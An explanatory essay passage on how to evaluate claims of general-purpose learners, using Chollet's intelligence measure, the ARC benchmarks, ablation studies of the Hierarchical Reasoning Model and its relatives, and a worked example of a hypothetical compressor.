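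Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, turned this idea into mathematics. They treat the agent as a small part of a larger computation, such as a pattern of cells in a cellular automaton. Its memory is then necessarily smaller than its world. They propose that it should maximise its *interactivity*, defined as

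K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour).

The measure is high when behaviour is complex but predictable from the past:

| Behaviour | Complexity alone | Complexity given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | Low | Low | Low |
| Coin flips | High | High | Low |
| A long random block, repeated forever | High | Low | High |

As the last row shows, an agent can get a high score from a fixed routine. The proof that an agent must keep learning is about a practical version of the measure, which compares the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy. If learning stops, both make the same errors and the score is zero. The conclusion therefore follows almost directly from the choice of goal, and it doesn't show that an agent with another goal, such as winning at chess, must learn forever.

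Lewandowski and colleagues trained agents to maximise this score while seeing only their own actions. An ordinary deep network soon collapsed into unpredictable behaviour. A deep network made only of linear layers kept its score up by producing a slowly changing wave, and did even better with more layers. But any number of linear layers can compute only linear functions, so this network could never learn exclusive-or. The experiment shows a weakness in the usual networks, but the network that avoids it is too limited to be a general learner.

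In 2025, Sutton presented a proposed architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". Every part of the agent keeps learning while it acts. The agent picks out features of its experience, sets itself the task of bringing each one about, learns how to do so, and learns to predict the results so that it can plan. The design contains no knowledge of any particular field, in line with the bitter lesson. But it needs deep networks that can learn continually and reliably, and Sutton acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to build them.

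## What tests would settle a new claim?

Developers usually announce a new general learner with a high score on some test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Chollet (2019) argued that a high score alone proves little about a system's ability to learn.

### Skill and what it cost to acquire

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it and can probably learn other things too. The same inference fails for a program, because its developers can give it skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data.

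Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, a learner's intelligence over a stated range of tasks is the average of

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Prior knowledge is the share of a solution's information that the learner has before training, and experience is the share it gets from training data. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution missing from the shortest program that handles the training cases. Suppose two learners reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, and both start with 10% of the solution. If one needs another 10% from data and the other needs 70%, their denominators (prior knowledge plus experience) are 0.2 and 0.8, so the first scores four times as high.

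Nobody can calculate these shares exactly, because Chollet defines them with Kolmogorov complexity. The formula also leaves out computing time, so a universal search that needed only three examples would score very well even if it took a trillion years. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs tests based on Chollet's ideas, addresses this omission with its *Leaderboard*, which plots each system's score against its cost per task.

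### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test learning from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule, such as "keep only the largest shape", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and must produce its partner exactly, usually within two attempts.

The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so a solution to one rarely solves the next. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as what an object is and how to count. As a result, all solvers start with little relevant knowledge or experience, and with roughly the same amount. Some puzzles are secret, which makes it harder for developers to prepare their systems for them.

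| Version | What the solver must do | High score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with harder rules | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Explore an unfamiliar game and work out its goal | 81.2% with the standard set-up, 100% with a developer's own |

Claude Opus 5 achieved the first score, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Faisal (2026) reports the other scores in *ARC Prize 2026*, using the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 ran without internet access. The best entry a year earlier had scored only 24%. ARC Prize plans a fourth version of the benchmark, with tasks that require new ideas.

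ARC-AGI-3 scores are not comparable with the others. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a system's score on each level is (human actions / system's actions)², capped at 100%. A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1% on that level.

Large language models also train on an enormous amount of text before they attempt these puzzles, and an ARC score doesn't count that text as experience. Small networks that start from random weights are therefore a better comparison for a new short learner. One such network, with 76 million weights, reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

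### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) presented HRM, a small network that seemed to learn these puzzles from very little data. It had 27 million weights, set randomly before training. With about 1,000 training examples, it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 (ARC Prize gives the figure as 41%), ahead of some much larger language models. Wang and colleagues called it an advance toward "universal computation" and credited its brain-inspired design, in which a slow module plans and a fast one works out details.

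HRM produces an answer as follows:

1. The fast module updates its internal state twice, using the puzzle's input and the slow module's state.
2. The slow module updates its own state once, using the fast module's result.
3. After two such cycles, an output layer turns the slow module's state into a grid.
4. The network starts another pass from the states it has reached, and repeats this up to 16 times. During training, the program compares the grid with the correct answer after every pass and adjusts the weights.

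Each extra pass is a *refinement*, because the network can correct its previous answer.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM solved 32% of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% of 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks when the foundation tested it on secret puzzles. ARC Prize would have expected about 10% or less on the ARC-AGI-1 tasks if HRM had merely fitted the public puzzles, so that explanation is unlikely. Part of the drop from HRM's 41% score on the public puzzles may be chance, since a score on 100 tasks has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and the public and secret sets may differ in difficulty. The 2% on ARC-AGI-2 amounts to two or three puzzles, too few to support a claim of general reasoning.

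### What the ablations rule out

ARC Prize then changed one part of HRM at a time. In one experiment, it replaced only the two modules, using an ordinary transformer of the same size. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. With a single pass, the two were level. This rules out the two-speed design as the main source of the score. The design may still help a little, but HRM also used more computing than the transformer, which could explain part of the difference.

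The refinements mattered much more. One refinement instead of none added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled HRM's score. ARC Prize also trained a network with up to 16 passes and then allowed it only one pass per answer. It still beat a network trained with one pass by more than 15 points, so most of the benefit came from refinement during training, and extra passes when answering added less.

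Another experiment tested whether training on some puzzles helped HRM solve others. HRM had trained on the example pairs of 960 tasks, including the 400 it was later tested on. This was legitimate because the training data did not include the answers to the test grids. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 tasks, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM therefore mostly learned each puzzle's rule from that puzzle's own examples, rather than relying on a general skill built up on other puzzles. The 400 remaining tasks may still have helped each other, and ARC Prize did not have time to train on each one separately.

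Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, a critique with the same main title as the original paper, removed the slow module and enlarged the fast one. This made little difference on very hard Sudoku puzzles, which agrees with ARC Prize's result. But they disagree with ARC Prize about refinement while the model is answering. HRM learns a signal for when to stop, but the original code ignores it during tests. When they used the signal, Sudoku accuracy rose from about 55% to above 90%, apparently because extra passes had been spoiling correct answers. The two findings may be compatible, since ARC Prize tested different puzzles and mostly varied the number of passes.

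### Why HRM cannot attempt an unfamiliar puzzle

When HRM answers, it receives the test grid and an identifier for the puzzle, but none of the example pairs. The same grid could appear in a puzzle about mirror images and in another about filling holes, and only the identifier distinguishes the two puzzles. Each identifier has its own row in a table of adjustable numbers. Training on the example pairs adjusts that row until the row and the network's weights together produce the right transformation.

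A new puzzle has no trained row, so the network has no information about its rule. Someone has to add the puzzle's examples to the training data and train again, whereas a person can just look at the examples. ARC Prize retrained the network this way for the secret tasks, in a run that took over nine hours.

Counting the table also changes HRM's claimed size. HRM trains on up to 1,000 altered versions of each task, with the grid rotated, reflected or recoloured, and each version has its own identifier and row in the table. With 960 tasks and 512 numbers per row, the table could hold up to 490 million numbers, about 18 times the published 27 million. These numbers are part of the learned model, so they don't lengthen the learning algorithm, but "27 million parameters" is a poor description of what the model stores.

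The HRM team told ARC Prize that giving the network the examples directly had worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but that identifiers had worked significantly better on the small ARC set. ARC Prize did not repeat that comparison. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) later showed that a small network can use examples directly. Its 75-million-weight transformer, which started from random weights, reads one of the puzzle's examples along with the test grid. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks.

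### Simpler relatives of HRM

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with 7 million weights. The network keeps an answer and some working notes, improves the notes several times, then updates the answer. TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with 40.3% for HRM, and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 5.0%. It still uses identifiers and 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, so it has the same trouble with unfamiliar puzzles as HRM.

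Jolicoeur-Martineau published the ablations that the HRM paper lacked. These are for Sudoku, with 1,000 training puzzles and 423,000 test puzzles:

| Version of TRM | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| Four layers instead of two | 79.5% |
| One stored state instead of two | 71.9% |
| Error correction through only the last steps, as in HRM | 56.5% |

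The biggest loss came from a training shortcut that Wang and colleagues had defended partly on biological grounds. The design that did best on Sudoku replaces *attention*, the transformer's method of choosing relevant tokens, with fixed connections between cells. It solved none of the 30-by-30 mazes, while a version with attention solved 85.3%. The same training method worked on several kinds of puzzle, but only after a person had chosen the right network for each.

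Isaac Liao and Albert Gu went further in removing outside data. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), they start a new small network for every puzzle and train it to describe that puzzle's grids in as few bits as possible. The network then fills in the missing grid as its answer. ARC Prize cites a score of 21% for this method and expects HRM to score about the same if it were also trained on each puzzle separately. This is good evidence that compression can find rules from a handful of examples, although Liao and Gu built some knowledge about grids into the network, such as that colours are interchangeable.

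In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that recurrent transformers with a single state solved Sudoku about as well as HRM, while networks without repeated refinement did much worse. The roles of HRM's modules also changed with the task, so "planner" and "worker" are the kind of labels McDermott warned about. In Sudoku, the slow module's state held the developing solution, and freezing the fast module's state after the first pass made almost no difference. In mazes, swapping in the fast module's state from another maze ruined about half of the valid paths, while swapping the slow module's state had little effect until the last pass.

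Refinement is still not reliable reasoning. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that HRM tends to settle on the first stable state it reaches, and some of these states correspond to wrong answers.

### A procedure in order of cost

The HRM case took several teams more than a year to work through, and they could have avoided much of the confusion by asking some questions before training anything. The steps below start with those that take the least work.

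| Step | Counts for the claim | Counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the scope and what would refute it | Named tasks, budgets and a pass mark, all fixed in advance | "Any task", or a pass mark chosen after the results |
| 2. Check what the learner can represent | A learned model that fits in memory could solve each task | No possible learned model solves some claimed task |
| 3. Estimate search time and data | The estimate fits the budget, with a known source for most of the solution's bits | The estimate exceeds the budget many times over |
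| 4. Count hidden inputs | Little outside help, or help that suits every claimed task | Libraries, prepared data or earlier training contain most of the solution |
| 5. Compare with a tuned baseline at equal computing | A lead larger than the variation between runs | An ordinary learner does as well |
| 6. Run ablations | The score drops without the new part | The score hardly changes without it |
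| 7. Test held-out tasks and transfer | Similar scores on outsiders' tasks, and fewer examples needed after earlier tasks | A collapse on new tasks, or no saving from earlier ones |
| 8. Measure how results change with scale | Harder tasks come within reach at an affordable rate | Gains stop, or each small gain doubles the cost |

The first four steps require little more than reading and arithmetic. They can refute a claim but not establish it, because a learner may pass them all and still learn badly.

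A claim must be narrow enough for a test to refute it. For example, a test could refute the claim that an algorithm solves 40% of secret ARC-AGI-1 tasks within 12 hours using only ARC data, and HRM's score of 32% would be moderate evidence against it. No puzzle score could refute a claim about progress toward "universal computation". This procedure suits working claims, whereas a limit claim needs a proof.

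To test representation, the designer can try to write out by hand the model that the algorithm would have to learn for a simple case of each claimed task. This would have shown in minutes that a single perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or. It would also have shown that HRM has no way to take in the examples of a new puzzle without more training.

Search time is harder to estimate, because a designer may hope the learner finds shortcuts. One test that takes little compute is to train the learner on parity with correct labels, starting with 10 digits and adding a few at a time. If the time doubles with every added digit, the learner is in effect trying every set of positions. That result refutes a claim that the learner can find every short rule, though it doesn't affect a claim about photographs.

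Hidden inputs include the test set-up as well as the code and data. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one language model scored 7.8% in the official set-up and 38.3% with two settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarise old material. Chollet accepts general settings that are open to every user, if testers report them, but not software made for the benchmark. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with hand-made supporting software scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, which shows the reason for this rule.

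The choice of baseline can account for most of an apparent advance. Wang and colleagues compared HRM with a network of equal size that scored 21%, a gap of about 19 points. When ARC Prize gave a transformer the same refinements as HRM, the gap was only about 5 points. The comparison should also match computing, because size is a poor guide to it. TRM's ARC training took four graphics processors about three days, or nearly 300 processor-hours. Cognizant's transformer has ten times as many weights, but training and answering together took a little over four hours on one processor of the same type. Both learners should also get the same number of tuning runs.

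Ablations need several random starts per version, and some should remove two parts at once, because gains can overlap. Finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it, so tests should also remove that information. Rodrigues and Kang could tell from HRM's internal signals, with about 90% accuracy, whether its Sudoku grid broke a rule. But erasing those signals hurt performance no more than erasing random ones.

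Secret tasks lose some of their value once developers know the format. Anthropic built Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public, and the model scored nearly four times the previous record on it. The Decoder reports a much smaller gain on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The best held-out tasks therefore come from outsiders who design them after the developers have frozen the code. To measure transfer, testers can count the examples a learner needs for a new task, once from a fresh start and once after learning other tasks. If the count falls from 1,000 to 100, earlier learning has reduced the examples needed by 90%.

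Testing a method at one size can't show whether it will keep improving as it is scaled up. As Jolicoeur-Martineau increased the amount of recursion in TRM, accuracy on Sudoku rose from 63.2% to 81.9% and then 87.4%, but fell to 84.2% with further recursion. Adding layers also lowered accuracy. The model probably overfit because it had only 1,000 training puzzles, so a fair test has to increase the data along with the computation.

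### A 200-line compressor that learns any task

Suppose a programmer publishes a 200-line program called Squeeze. It tries programs written in a 16-instruction language, shortest first, until one reproduces the data. It then keeps running that program and uses the further output as its prediction. Successful programs become new instructions, as in OOPS. Squeeze has solved number sequences, repeating patterns and a few easy ARC puzzles, and its author says it can learn any task.

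Taken literally, the claim is false, because Putnam's proof gives a computable sequence that Squeeze fails to predict. The author could reasonably reply that this sequence has no practical importance. A better version of the claim would name ten kinds of task, including handwritten digits and English text, with 1,000 examples of each and one day of computing. To pass, Squeeze would have to come within 5 points of a tuned transformer on at least eight of them.

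Squeeze then passes the second step. Its language can express any computation, so a suitable program exists for every task on the list that has a computable solution.

It would probably fail at the third. Each instruction is one of 16, so it takes 4 bits. If Squeeze tests a billion programs per second, it can try every program of up to 11 instructions in about five hours, but needs three and a half days for up to 12. Its limit for one day is 11 instructions, or 44 bits. A thousand computers would raise the limit to 14 instructions. Even the smallest "genome" that Shuvaev and colleagues used for digit recognition had nearly 600 weights. A much shorter recogniser may exist, but there is no reason to expect one with 11 instructions.

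The author might answer that Squeeze doesn't have to find the whole program at once, because each useful piece already shortens the description. This is the right kind of answer, but it has to be checked for each task. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades takes 6,272 bits to store, while its label takes about 3.3 bits. Squeeze could save hundreds of bits per image by describing the blank background better, without learning anything about digits, so it should compress only the labels, with the images given. A rule such as "an image with very little ink is probably a 1" would then noticeably shorten the description of the labels, whereas no partial rule would do so on noisy parity.

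If the author adds such a stepwise search, the later steps become worth doing. The first thing to check for hidden help is the instruction set. If "reflect the grid" is one instruction and would otherwise take ten, it saves 36 bits and makes the search for any program that uses it about 70 billion times faster. Such an instruction is fine for ARC but doesn't help with English. On ARC, the obvious comparisons are with Liao and Gu's method, which also works by compression, and Cognizant's transformer. An ablation should switch off the stored programs, since the claim that Squeeze learns from experience depends on them.

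Before running any of those comparisons, the author can check the search itself in a day or two by timing Squeeze on related tasks whose shortest solutions are known to be 6 to 11 instructions long. If the time grows about 16-fold with each added instruction, Squeeze is an ordinary universal search. If it grows much more slowly, even on tasks chosen by someone else, something in those 200 lines is shortening the search.
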